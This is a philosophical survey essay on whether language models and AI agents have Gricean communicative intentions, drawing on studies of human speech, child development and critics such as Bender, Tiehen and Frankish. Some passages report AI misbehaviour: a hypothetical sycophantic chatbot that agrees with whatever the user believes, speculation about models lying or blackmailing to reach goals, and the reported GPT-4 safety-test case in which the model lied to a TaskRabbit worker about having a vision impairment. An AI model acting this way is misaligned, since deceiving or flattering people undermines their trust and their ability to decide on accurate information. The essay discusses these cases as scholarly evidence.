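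A defender of Grice could say that the thief has a conditional intention, to ask about the library if the stranger is a priest. Pavese and Radulescu answer that the priest will take him to have an unconditional intention to ask about the library, which he does not have, so the priest has not strictly recognised anything. This counts against the exact wording of Grice's definition, but it does not support the view that speakers can do without communicative intentions altogether, because the thief is thinking harder about his hearer than most people do.

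Most people think rather little about their hearers. In a 1996 experiment by William Horton and the psychologist Boaz Keysar, speakers described a shape to a listener while they could see a second shape to compare it with. When the listener could not see the second shape, speakers with plenty of time relied on it less, for instance by not calling a circle "small" because it was smaller than the hidden one. Speakers in a hurry relied on it whether or not the listener could see it. Listeners make the same kind of mistake. They sometimes look at or even reach for an object that fits the description from their own side but that the speaker cannot see.

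These results are evidence against the idea that people keep a detailed model of each other's knowledge throughout a conversation. But a hurried speaker who says "the small circle" still wants her listener to realise which circle she means, even though her words are poor evidence of it.

### Hearing a word one did not say

Speakers might not know exactly what they mean until they hear themselves say it. In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) tested this idea against the usual view that a speaker first forms a clear message and then checks her words against it.

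Swedish speakers saw the names of colours on a screen and said what colour the letters were. If the word "green" appeared in grey letters, the right answer was "grey". They wore headphones that muffled outside sound and played their own voice back to them. On four of the 250 words, a computer blocked the speaker's voice and played an earlier recording of her instead, so that she said "grey" and heard herself say "green", or the reverse. (The Swedish words, *grå* and *grön*, begin with the same sounds.) The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

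The analysis covered 78 speakers and 155 swaps. When the recording was within the intended timing window of 5 to 20 milliseconds, speakers noticed 32% of the swaps, and very few had more than a vague hunch. Across all timings, speakers did not notice 91 swaps, and in 85% of these they took the inserted word to be their own.

Critics put the detection rate at 73%, using trials that Lind and colleagues had excluded. Most of these trials came after a speaker had already noticed a swap. Lind, Hall and colleagues point out in their reply, *Auditory feedback is used for self comprehension* (2015), that such speakers listen for further tricks, which people do not do in ordinary conversation. Counting only the first swap each speaker heard gives 38%. This seems the fairest figure because it doesn't require deciding which later trials to drop. It still means that most people missed the first swap.

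The two sides also disagree about how the task affected speakers' ability to check their own speech. *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* suggests that naming colours under distraction left speakers with less attention for their own voices. Lind and colleagues think the task made checking unusually easy, because there was a right answer and the speaker had just seen it.

Lind and colleagues conclude that a speaker's intentions can be less definite than we suppose, and that she works out what she has said partly from her own voice and the situation. The breakdown of the 91 unnoticed swaps suggests a more modest conclusion:

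| What the speaker did | Swaps |
|---|---|
| Answered with the word she had heard | 35 |
| Corrected herself without being asked to | 15 |
| Gave the right word, and explained afterwards that she was correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Unclear | 14 |

In 42 of the 77 cases where speakers accepted the inserted word, they treated it as a slip. They were wrong about what they had said, but they still knew what they should have said. Some may have remembered the colour on the screen and not their own intention, so this does not prove that they had a clear message in mind beforehand. But even the speakers who answered "green" had in fact said "grey", which was correct, so something had guided them to the right word before they heard anything. The experiment is good evidence that people rely on their ears to learn what they have said. It is much weaker evidence that they did not intend to say anything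 in particular. (Language models, by contrast, can disown words that they did not choose.)

The swap also worked because "green" was a believable mistake. Lind and colleagues would expect someone naming a picture of a cat to reject "mat". Naming colours for a computer is barely communication, so the result may not apply to a speaker who is trying to tell somebody something.

### Young children and thoughts about thoughts

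The developmental objection is more serious, because it concerns toddlers, who do communicate but probably can't do the reasoning that Sperber's analysis requires. Suppose one forager points at the ground to tell another that there are tubers to dig up. On Sperber's analysis, the second forager must grasp that the first intends her to believe that he intends her to believe that there are tubers. Richard Moore's *Gricean Communication and Cognitive Development* cites a study in which children of 10 and 11 followed three such layers only slightly better than chance, and four no better than chance. In another study, six-year-olds could reason about beliefs about beliefs but five-year-olds could not.

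Sperber answers that people are born with a special ability to think these layered thoughts. Moore objects that this assumes a solution without explaining it. The tests may be too hard, since infants have done better on false-belief tests that do not require them to talk. But no test has shown that infants can handle four layers, and Moore thinks that communicating does not require that ability.

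In Moore's example, a forager needs a digging stick that his companion is holding. If he points at the ground while she is looking elsewhere, she won't notice. If he jumps up and down, she may look at him without knowing what he wants. So he first gets her attention, in a way that makes clear he wants something from her, and then points. Moore calls the first step an act of address and the second a sign. The sign conveys what she is to do, and the address shows that the sign is for her. Moore argues that in doing both, the forager intends her to look at the ground and intends her to recognise that intention. He takes this to meet the requirements of Grice's account, as long as the forager is not also trying to deceive her.

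The forager can have these intentions one at a time. He intends her to attend and respond to his gesture, and he intends her to look at the ground. She has to recognise both intentions, but she doesn't have to hold a four-layered thought or understand that beliefs can be false. Chimpanzees appear to have the abilities this takes. If Moore is right, children could begin communicating with simple intentions, learn a language that way, and later use it to build the more complicated thoughts.

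The weak point is the step from the forager's getting his companion's attention to his intending that she recognise his intention. He might call out only because a gesture she doesn't see has no effect, much as he might light a lamp before holding up a picture. Moore suggests distinguishing the two by what he does when the gesture fails. If he understands what he is doing, he will call again if she didn't see the gesture, but try a different one if she saw it and misunderstood. The toddlers who corrected an adult's misunderstanding even after getting the toy they wanted are some evidence that young children understand this. Language learning may even favour Grice, since Mandy Simons (2016) argues in *Convention, Intention, and the Conversational Record* that it supports treating communicative intentions as more basic than conventions.

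The American philosopher Ruth Millikan thought that hearers do not normally need to consider the speaker's mind. In her view, a form of words stays in use because using it has often benefited both speakers and hearers, much as hearts persist because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive. The function of "It is raining" is to give hearers a true belief about the weather. A hearer can form that belief directly from the sentence, just as she could by looking out of the window. She thinks about what the speaker intends only when something has gone wrong.

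Brain research gives this some support, since the areas that process language are largely separate from those involved in thinking about other people's minds, but we would expect the same thing if Harris is right about a separate language system. Sperber objects that speakers and hearers have different interests. A speaker gains from being believed whether or not he is honest, while the hearer gains only if he is, so she has reason to consider who is talking. Millikan could reply that a hearer can distrust an unreliable speaker without thinking about his mind, just as she can distrust a bad thermometer. It is harder for Millikan to explain how a guest understands the host who invites her to stay by saying that the last train has gone. The guest can learn about the train from the sentence alone, but not about the invitation.

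### Does this let language models in?

The philosopher Nuhu Osman Attah uses the human evidence to defend language models against several critics who say that models are not competent speakers because they lack communicative intentions. Justin Tiehen, for example, argues that speech acts need intentions that only a creature with theory of mind can have, and that models have no theory of mind because they cannot learn or understand causal relations. Attah replies that the critics rely on strong Gricean assumptions about linguistic competence that are now known to be false of people. Without those assumptions, he argues, a fair comparison of people and models gives no good reason to suppose that models lack communicative intentions.

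If the strong assumption is that ordinary speakers entertain four layers of thought about each other, Attah is probably right that it fails, and young children are the best evidence. But the research on slips, hurried speech and swapped words doesn't show people asking for things without wanting the hearer to realise that they are asking. Attah's conclusion therefore depends mostly on his last step, the claim that without the strong standard there is no reason left to exclude models. But even if that standard is too hard for toddlers, models may still fail an easier one.

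Moore's standard is easier to meet, but it still excludes some systems. A network that has only learned to continue text shows no sign of wanting anything from whoever reads the result. A chatbot is a less clear case. It will rephrase an answer that the user has misunderstood, which is one of Moore's signs of understanding, but it hardly has to address the user, who is already reading the chat window. An agent does roughly what Moore's forager does if it emails a hotel, writes again when nobody replies, and explains the dates differently when the clerk gets them wrong.

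The agent could still fail the requirement that it have a goal and write to the clerk because of that goal. Moore assumes that foragers and chimpanzees meet this requirement. Critics of language models can drop the demand for layered thoughts and still deny that a model has any goals, but they then need an argument about goals. The failures of human speakers don't provide that argument or rule it out.

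## What is the case that language models have no communicative intentions?

Critics give different reasons for thinking that a language model intends nothing by its words. Some say it has learned from text alone, or that its training rewards the wrong thing. Others say it can't represent other minds, or that it has no body and nothing to lose. A good answer to one of these arguments may not answer the others. The critics were also writing about different systems, some about programs that could only continue a text and others about chatbots that use tools.

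### The octopus

The best-known argument comes from the computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020). *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I between the set of expressions E and the set of communicative intents I. M contains the pairs (e, i) such that people can use e to evoke i. An intent is whatever the speaker wants to achieve, such as passing on information, getting someone to open a window or just being sociable. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. A program trained only on text is given the expressions but never the intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation, however much text it is trained on.

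In their illustration, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how B will reply to A. One day it feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said this when A wrote about similar things. Then a bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has no idea what A is talking about and can't help.

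The octopus does have intentions, since it wants company and is trying to pass for B. But it can't intend to tell A anything about rope, because it doesn't know what rope is. So the story shows, at most, that a system trained on text couldn't aim to tell anyone about the things its words refer to, which leaves open whether it could have other aims.

One reply is that a model can learn more from text than the story suggests. The octopus only overhears two people chatting, while a language model is trained on field guides and survival manuals. Bender and Koller answer that no amount of text connects the word "coconut" to a coconut. This seems right if the task is to pick out the coconut on a table. But helping A with the bear mostly requires knowing how sticks and bears behave, which people have described at length. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model trained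 only to continue text, the output was "You're not going to get away with this!", whereas current chatbots give sensible advice.

Bender and Koller also point out that children don't learn a language from passive exposure. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. This is good evidence about children, but language models have learned fluent German grammar from passive exposure, so it is poor evidence about machines.

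A better reply is that the argument no longer applies to the systems people use. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from other training, such as training on text paired with photographs, records of whether a message achieved its purpose, or unit tests (short checks that code gives the right output). Post-training already uses ratings and tests of code, and developers train many models on captioned images. The remaining question is how much a model learns this way. It learns a good deal from tests about what code does, but much less from ratings about what anybody meant by a sentence.

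### Readers who supply the intent

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that people can't help reading fluent text as though somebody meant something by it. If the system that produced the text meant nothing, readers have supplied the meaning themselves, and their sense of having understood someone is an illusion. The phrase "stochastic parrots" comes from this paper ("stochastic" means governed by chance). The paper appeared before ChatGPT and discussed models such as BERT and GPT-3. Most of it is about other dangers of ever larger models, such as their environmental impact and training data too vast to document.

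The viewers who saw random dots "chasing" each other show that people do have this habit. But people also read each other's messages this way, and they are usually right that somebody meant something. The argument gives us a reason not to treat fluency as evidence of an intention. To show that there is no intention, it has to assume that the model means nothing, and that assumption needs separate support. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, quote the passage and add that this reasoning, taken far enough, would make even the meaning of human speech depend on whoever interprets it.

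Bender has not softened her position. Bender and Inie's *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (June 2026) recommends wording that assigns agency to the people who use a system and not to the system. Such wording may well prevent confusion, but it can't settle whether a system has intentions.

### The wrong kind of decision-making

Stone and Stojnić think chatbots' sentences have their ordinary meanings, but they doubt that chatbots intend to communicate. Their doubts start from how developers post-train a chatbot. Developers often use people's ratings to train a reward model, a second network that predicts how much people would like a reply. They then adjust the chatbot so its replies score well.

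A host who tells a guest that the last train has gone wants to convey a particular proposition. A reward model scores text, and Stone and Stojnić point out that nothing guarantees it will consistently favour texts that convey one proposition over texts that convey another. It may instead favour certain words. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds that he thinks it is P. A sycophantic chatbot might say yes in either case, answering "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right.

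But a trained system need not aim at what its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet a man who warns his neighbour about a loose step is thinking about the step. Similarly, a chatbot might come to score well by keeping track of whether a train has gone and choosing words that convey this. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, suggests more cautiously that post-training arguably gives models implicit goals, such as following instructions, and that prompts may add others. The reward model is also used during training, and a chatbot normally answers users without it. Stone and Stojnić are therefore too quick to treat it as the chatbot's own preferences.

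Developers now use other rewards too. If a model is rewarded only for solving a mathematical problem correctly, any wording of the right answer earns more reward than any wording of a wrong one. That reward favours a proposition, but it doesn't favour telling anyone the proposition, because the model earns it whether or not a person reads the answer.

Stone and Stojnić next argue that optimising differs from committing oneself. According to the theories of intention they rely on, someone who forms an intention largely stops weighing the alternatives. A woman who has decided to take the 8.15 train looks for her ticket and ignores coach times, even if a coach would suit her better. A system that looks for the best available reply each time need not make such a commitment.

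They deny that newer techniques help. Retrieved documents, software tools and step-by-step reasoning may constrain what a chatbot writes and make it more coherent, but in their view the same reward model still guides the choice. They add that such techniques make it even harder to see what the system's choices are based on.

This is a bigger concession than it seems, because on the theories they use, much of what an intention does is constrain later choices. Suppose an agent booking a hotel writes "Book Tuesday, or Wednesday if Tuesday is full". The line stays in its input, so it can influence everything the agent writes afterwards. When the hotel replies that Tuesday is full, the agent asks about Wednesday without reconsidering whether to book a hotel at all. That looks like a commitment, though a limited one. It counts as one only if the written plan guides what follows and the agent doesn't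 abandon it at the first distraction, and researchers can test both conditions.

Stone and Stojnić also say that these techniques don't make a model better at recognising what a user needs to know. This is plausible for a retrieved document, which usually contains nothing about the user, but less so for an agent that exchanges emails, because a clerk's reply can reveal what he has misunderstood.

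Stone and Stojnić's hardest objection to answer concerns recognition. Ratings reflect what many raters liked, not what the present user thinks, and raters may like a reply because it is clear, polite or flattering. Grice's much more specific requirement is that the audience's state of mind should change because they recognise the speaker's intention. Stone and Stojnić ask what it would mean to make this a requirement on a reward.

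Suppose developers reward an agent whenever a hotel clerk confirms a booking. The agent gets no reward if the clerk takes its email for an advertisement, but it may get one if he recognises the email as a request. Over many such tasks, training would favour messages that people recognise as requests. The agent might still learn only which phrases work, without representing what the clerk recognises. But the reward would depend partly on recognition, so training by reward doesn't in itself rule out an agent that intends its requests to be recognised. The objection is strong against a chatbot trained only to please raters, but weaker against an agent trained on tasks that require other people's cooperation.

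### Minds as causes

Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026), takes no position on whether models can have intentions. He argues that they can't have intentions about minds, which would be enough to rule out communicative ones. His argument rests on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who distinguishes three levels of claims about the world:

- Association: how likely y is if one observes x, written P(y | x).
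- Intervention: how likely y is if one makes x happen, written P(y | do(x)).
- Counterfactuals: how likely y would have been if x had been different, given what actually happened.

Tiehen's example comes from church records kept in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the local church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The researchers who studied the records thought that dry spells in that region tend to lead to rain and also lead people to pray. The correlation would also fit if prayer caused rain, but the two explanations predict different results if somebody prays for a reason unrelated to a dry spell, such as to spoil a softball game. In symbols, P(rain | prayer) > P(rain) does not imply P(rain | do(prayer)) > P(rain).

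Pearl holds that no system can infer causes from statistical associations alone; it must start with some causal assumptions. Standard neural networks have none built in, so Tiehen concludes that language models don't understand causation. He also argues that understanding beliefs and desires requires a theory of what causes them and what they cause, so models don't understand those either. On the Gricean account he uses, the intention behind an assertion is about the hearer's beliefs, and nobody can have such an intention without some concept of a belief.

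Tiehen imagines that the church in Murcia uses a chatbot to handle prayer requests. Whenever someone mentions a drought, the chatbot writes "Please God, make it rain". Tiehen thinks the chatbot isn't praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand the words and respond.

Tiehen assumes Pearl's view of neural networks and acknowledges that some researchers disagree. One reason for doubt is that text, unlike a rainfall record, includes the results of many experiments and statements about causes, such as that dry spells lead people to pray. Pearl allows that a machine could use causal models made by people, and it isn't obvious why the causal claims in books could not serve some of the same purposes. Tiehen would probably answer that a model learns only how the word "causes" is used with other words. He says much the same about "belief" and "desire" when he explains how models pass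 psychologists' tests.

That answer is less convincing for models trained by acting and seeing the results. An agent that runs a command and reads the output has caused what it observes. Its training resembles a randomised trial, because its action x depends only on its input, c, and on the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. Dry weather can influence both prayer and rain, but a hidden factor can influence both the agent's action and the outcome only through c. So for any outcome y, P(y | x, c) = P(y | do(x), c). The agent is therefore learning from interventions, and Pearl's objection to learning from passive observation does not apply.

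Even so, such a model need not acquire a causal theory. Tiehen notes that Pearl thinks most animals remain at the level of association, although they have bodies and constantly act on the world. A model might likewise learn that a certain action works in a certain situation without representing why. Also, much of what the model acts on is software, which has no beliefs. Ratings record how words affect people, but only as a score or a preference. Training by action therefore removes Tiehen's reason for thinking that a model can't understand minds, but it doesn't show that the model understands them.

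The argument also assumes that people understand each other through a causal theory. Some philosophers think we instead use our own minds to simulate other people's, a view Tiehen sets aside.

Tiehen argues that theory of mind is so useful that a model which had it should use it all the time, by bargaining, pleading, threatening or lying to get what it wants. He found little sign of this. If models regularly seemed to lie or blackmail people in pursuit of their goals, he would find that far more convincing than high scores on psychologists' tests, and he accepts that research on models that appear to deceive people is relevant. But developers post-train chatbots to be helpful and harmless, which discourages pleading and threats, so the absence of such behaviour is weak evidence that a chatbot doesn't understand minds.

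### Bodies and stakes

Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, follow the enactive approach, which treats thinking and talking as things that living bodies do to keep going. A body is always running down, so it has to act, and acting uses energy and makes it hungry again. They see a similar pattern in conversation. People who are doing something together risk getting out of step, so they talk to stay coordinated, and what they say creates new chances of misunderstanding. Language models have no body to maintain and no part in this shared activity. Birhane and McGann argue that ChatGPT risks nothing when it produces a sentence and isn't trying to achieve anything by it.

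Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use online to get past automatic filters. People write "unalive" for "dead", and sex workers call themselves "accountants", because they badly want to keep talking about something that a platform makes hard to discuss. Birhane and McGann grant that a model might swap words if prompted, but they doubt that it would do so unprompted out of a need to say something. They argue that if models felt such pressure, we would already see them steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about. Post-training complicates this test too, since developers want chatbots to stick to the user's subject.

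Some of their evidence concerns behaviour that training can change. They cite research finding that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification every 84 seconds on average, and suggest that language models rarely do. They also describe a chat from April 2023 in which ChatGPT lost track of the conversation. Current assistants, however, often ask questions before starting a long task.

In similar tests in July 2024, Piwek had two chatbots multiply large numbers and then disputed their answers. Gemini always conceded that he was right, even when he was clearly wrong, while ChatGPT offered each time to calculate again. Piwek thought neither behaved like a speaker who cares about what they contribute and how others judge it. Developers could train a chatbot to stand by a correct answer, but people would still disagree about whether it cared.

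The claim about stakes is harder to test. A woman who tells a stranger the time may have nothing at stake in the answer, but she still means what she says. Birhane and McGann could reply that she is a creature to whom things matter, and that she would otherwise have no aims. But this assumes that only something with its own existence to maintain can have aims, which Grice's definition neither requires nor rules out. Birhane and McGann treat agency as part of what defines living systems, so anyone who doesn't already accept their definition has little reason to accept their conclusion.

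This argument helps explain why many people hesitate to say that an AI agent wants the hotel room it is trying to book. If the booking falls through, the traveller has nowhere to sleep, but nothing bad happens to the agent.

### Which arguments could new training overturn?

The arguments about reference, recognition and causation all rest on the claim that training leaves out something a speaker needs, so their strength depends on how developers trained the particular model. The argument from stakes is about what models are, and further training of the same kinds does not affect it.

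| What the model lacks, according to the argument | Trained only to continue text | Also trained on people's ratings | Also trained by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of what words refer to | Strong | Weaker | Weaker still |
| A reward that depends on being recognised | Strong | Strong | Depends on whether its tasks involve other people |
| Anything but correlations to learn from | Strong, if Pearl is right | Fairly strong | Fails |
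| Anything at stake | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The argument about commitment falls between the two groups. A network that only picks the next token may not be committed to any plan, but the software around it can keep a plan in its input for hours. Engineers could therefore weaken this argument by changing the network's input, without further training.

Some claims about what language models are depend partly on how the models were trained. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes them as mathematical models of how tokens are distributed in an enormous body of human writing. This description fits a network trained only to continue text better than it fits a post-trained chatbot. The paper also says that a language model is not an animal and doesn't share a world with us as other speakers do. The first of these points remains true after post-training.

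Birhane and McGann allow that engineers might one day build artificial speakers, but they say that fluent text could never be evidence of success. They think engineers would have to build something whose continued existence was at risk and depended on what it did, and that rewarding a model for better replies would not be enough.

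## On what views would a model, or the character it plays, have such intentions?

Interpretivists, unlike Birhane and McGann, think that fluent text can be evidence of a speaker. In their view, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them best explains and predicts its behaviour, and most of a chatbot's behaviour is text. This view gives a positive reason to attribute goals to models, whereas Attah's argument mainly removed an unfair standard.

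### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do, and Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, applies them to chatbots. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, which is hopeless for a network with billions of adjustable values. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will do what it was built to do. From the intentional stance, we work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. For example, we can predict that a thirsty animal that sees a pond will probably walk to it, unless it also believes that there is a predator there.

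Dennett held that if the intentional stance reliably predicts a great deal of a system's behaviour, the system really has beliefs, even if they aren't written down anywhere inside it. But he also thought that we should use this stance only where the physical and design stances can't practically do as well, and should attribute no more detail than the predictions need. A thermostat can't tell rooms from boilers, so it doesn't believe that the room is too hot. At most, it believes that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property.

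Frankish tried the strategy on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), which told him that the novelist Balzac had married in Berdychiv, Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, and where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where he married. The answers were all consistent with the first one. Anyone who attributed to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted their gist, though not their wording. From the design stance, one could predict only that ChatGPT would reply appropriately, as one could with a chatbot in a language one doesn't know. The strategy has limits. In another trial ChatGPT gave the place as Paris, and models' answers sometimes contradict each other in ways that no set of beliefs explains.

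ChatGPT can also be accurately described as continuing text, but Frankish points out that predicting its answers from that description would require very detailed information about which words follow which.

So far this only supports attributing a belief. The description "It wants to tell me where Balzac married" also predicts what happens when telling fails. Suppose the user replies that he will look for the church in Berlin. A chatbot that wants him to know where the wedding was will correct him. The description "It continues text" predicts the correction only if we add that the text is a conversation in which somebody helpful is trying to inform somebody else, which already uses the idea of wanting to tell.

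### A game for one player

Frankish grants ChatGPT beliefs but not the desire to communicate them. When we take the intentional stance, we attribute to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People have communicative desires because they need each other's cooperation. A language model has no needs and gains nothing by informing anyone, so it seems implausible that it has such desires. But beliefs don't produce behaviour without a desire, and people don't usually utter sentences for no purpose. If we deny the model communicative desires, it is hard to say why it writes anything.

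Frankish's solution is to compare chatbots with chess computers. We predict a chess computer's moves by supposing that it wants to take a bishop, without supposing that it enjoys chess. At a minimum, we need to attribute to it a desire to play. Frankish suggests that a chatbot likewise wants only to play what he calls the chat game. The single player receives text from an unknown source and must produce replies that are cooperative by human standards, which roughly means informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Instructions can change the rules, for instance by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, ChatGPT wrote that Balzac married in Berdychiv because it believed this and believed that saying so was a good move, not because it intended to inform anybody. People's talk can't be explained in the same way, because it is connected to everything else they do.

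Treating the chatbot as a player of the chat game also predicts that it will correct the user about Berlin, since a cooperative player corrects misunderstandings. The two attributions predict much the same replies in an ordinary chat, and Frankish prefers the one that assumes less. His point about needs adds little, because he attributes a desire to a chess computer, which has no needs either.

The more behaviour there is to explain, the more we may need to assume. Suppose an agent emails a colleague to ask for a password, finds the password in a file, and writes again to say that it no longer needs help. We would expect this if the agent wanted the password, but not if it were only playing the chat game, which has no moves outside the conversation. We could widen the game to include searching files and getting help from people, but then the player would sometimes have to make people understand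 it in order to do well. A woman who plays charades only because she likes games still intends, while playing, that her partner recognise what she is trying to get across.

### Is behaviour enough?

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute much more to ChatGPT. In their 2025 book *Going Whole Hog*, they call it "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" (quoted in Stone and Stojnić) and say that it knows, believes and wants things. They start from what ChatGPT appears to do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, and argue that we make sense of this by attributing a whole set of attitudes at once. Someone who answers a question, for example, normally understands it, has a view about the answer and wants to give it. Because these attributions support each other, the case that ChatGPT wants things doesn't have to rest on any single reply.

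The argument is weakest at its starting point, the claim that ChatGPT answers questions. Frankish denies that ChatGPT suggests or informs at all, and thinks it only makes moves that look like suggesting and informing. If "answering" just means producing the right reply, a pocket calculator answers questions too. If it means trying to tell the questioner something, the argument assumes what it is supposed to show. Cappelen and Dever can fairly reply that a calculator does nothing else that fits with wanting to tell people things, while ChatGPT does a great deal. But the argument then depends on how much of this behavior ChatGPT shows, and on whether something simpler explains it.

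DeVita objects in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism attributes mental states to AI systems too freely. People certainly attribute them too freely. In *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, Bonard recalls ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist in about 200 lines of code. If a user mentioned his mother, it might reply "Tell me more about your family". Although the secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on it for months, she asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

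Interpretivists can answer that ELIZA fails their test. Its keyword rules predict its replies better than attributing a belief about mothers to it would, and anyone who attributed such a belief would expect sensible follow-up questions that ELIZA couldn't produce.

Blockhead, a machine the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, is a problem for views on which only behaviour matters. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, describe it as having a stored reply, written in advance by a large team, for anything a questioner might say. It would behave just like an intelligent speaker, but most philosophers think it would not be intelligent. On these views, Blockhead wants to tell people things. I think this is a good objection to the claim that having an intention is just behaving in a certain way. It is a much weaker objection to using behaviour as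 evidence of intention, since there are far too many possible conversations for anyone to build Blockhead.

On interpretivism, it is also harder to justify attributing communicative intentions than simpler ones, because of Dennett's rule against attributing more than we need. Suppose an agent emails a hotel clerk to ask for a quiet room, and the clerk misreads the email as a complaint and offers a quiet room as an apology. If the agent just accepts, wanting the room explains everything it did. If the agent also tells the clerk that it was making a request, we have some reason to think it wanted him to recognise the request, as with the toddlers who corrected an adult after getting their toy. This evidence would not be conclusive, since developers may have trained the agent to clear up misunderstandings whether or not doing so serves its aims.

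### Conditions for belief and desire

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether models meet the conditions for belief and desire in existing theories. They say that almost all of these theories appeal to some combination of inner representations of the world and stable tendencies to act.

They think the evidence for inner representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a second, smaller network to predict from the first model's internal activity whether each of the board's 64 squares was black, white or empty, and its error rate was 1.7%. The first model also played equally well after an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training data, so it had not simply memorised games.

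The evidence about action is less clear. A small change to a prompt can change what a model does, so it is hard to say what the model is aiming at. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in the poetry written yesterday. Or perhaps one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation, and a model does not always write what it believes. The second reply allows the model to have a stable goal, but the more its words depart from its beliefs, the less we can learn about those beliefs from what it writes.

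Coding agents seem to strengthen the case for such intentions. They divide a task into parts, write a plan, follow it, and try again when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein note three complications: the user sets the goal, each session starts afresh, and training may have produced competing tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. The first two matter little here. A secretary who books a room for her employer still intends the clerk to recognise her request, even if she has forgotten it a week later. Competing tendencies would matter more, since we could no longer say which aim an agent's email served. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the question remains open.

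*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that agents that keep their beliefs and plans as English sentences, and act on them, have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories. One is the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, which requires sentence-like representations that cause behaviour. In these agents, the English sentences fill that role. A theory that ties beliefs to how human minds work internally could still exclude them.

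### Having something to say and having a reason to say it

A speaker can express a thought without trying to achieve anything by it. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) therefore distinguish semantic intent from pragmatic intent. Words have semantic intent if they come from an inner representation of their meaning, and pragmatic intent if the speaker chooses them to achieve something.

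The case for semantic intent rests on a theory of concepts. We know what a postage stamp is mainly because we know how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery, which is why we could recognise a stamp made of glass or one bigger than a house. Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model that has learned these relations from text has part of the concept, even if it has never seen a stamp. If they are right, the octopus on the telegraph cable could have had something to communicate about coconuts. They also think models probably plan what they write implicitly, though less well than people do, but they offer much less evidence for this.

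Neither semantic intent nor pragmatic intent is a communicative intention. A man who mutters to himself about stamps has semantic intent. A man who talks loudly on the telephone about his yacht so that people at the next table will think he is rich has pragmatic intent as well, but he is not telling them anything, because he hides his purpose.

Millière and Buckner require more than an open purpose. They say that communicative intentions are fairly definite, last for some time, fit with the speaker's other beliefs and aims, and are often nested, as when a lecturer explains an objection to utilitarianism as part of teaching a course. In January 2024 they thought models largely lacked such intentions. For example, they doubted that there was any fact about what a model meant by "She left the company in a strong position", which could mean that the company was strong or that she was. Semantic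 intent might settle some cases like this, if the model's internal activity represented one reading and that representation led it to write the sentence.

They also discuss a possible exception from safety tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI reported in 2023. The model had access to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring freelance workers, and asked a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out computer programs. The worker jokingly asked whether he was talking to a robot. When the testers prompted the model to write out its reasoning, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

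This looks like pragmatic intent, since the model apparently chose a false sentence for its effect on the worker. If it was an intention at all, it was probably a communicative one too, because an excuse normally works only if the hearer recognises it as an explanation. Millière and Buckner are cautious because people had given the model its goal, and because this was one anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine. They also thought models lacked the capacity for long-term planning, but agents now routinely carry out long plans, so that part of their case against communicative intentions is now much weaker.

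### Whose intention would it be?

Millière and Buckner also point out that a model prompted to answer as a bird scientist tends to get its facts right, while the same model prompted to answer as a conspiracy theorist may write that birds are robots. It is hard to say that this network intends to inform people about birds. A network trained only to continue text will even write the user's side of a conversation as well as the assistant's. If anything intends to tell the user about Balzac, it may be the assistant character, or something that exists only for one conversation.

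Murray Shanahan describes chatbots as playing roles. In his account, a chatbot can play a whole distribution of characters at once instead of one fixed character. The conversation so far is compatible with many continuations. The character is patient in some and curt in others, and each new word rules some of them out. On this view, the assistant wants to tell the user about Balzac much as Hamlet wants revenge. Attributing this desire to the character helps us predict its next line, but it does not follow that anything apart from the character has the desire.

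*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* points out that a language model responds to our particular words, which a fictional character such as Tolkien's Frodo cannot do. An AI agent's request can also get somebody a real hotel room, even if we describe the agent as playing a customer.

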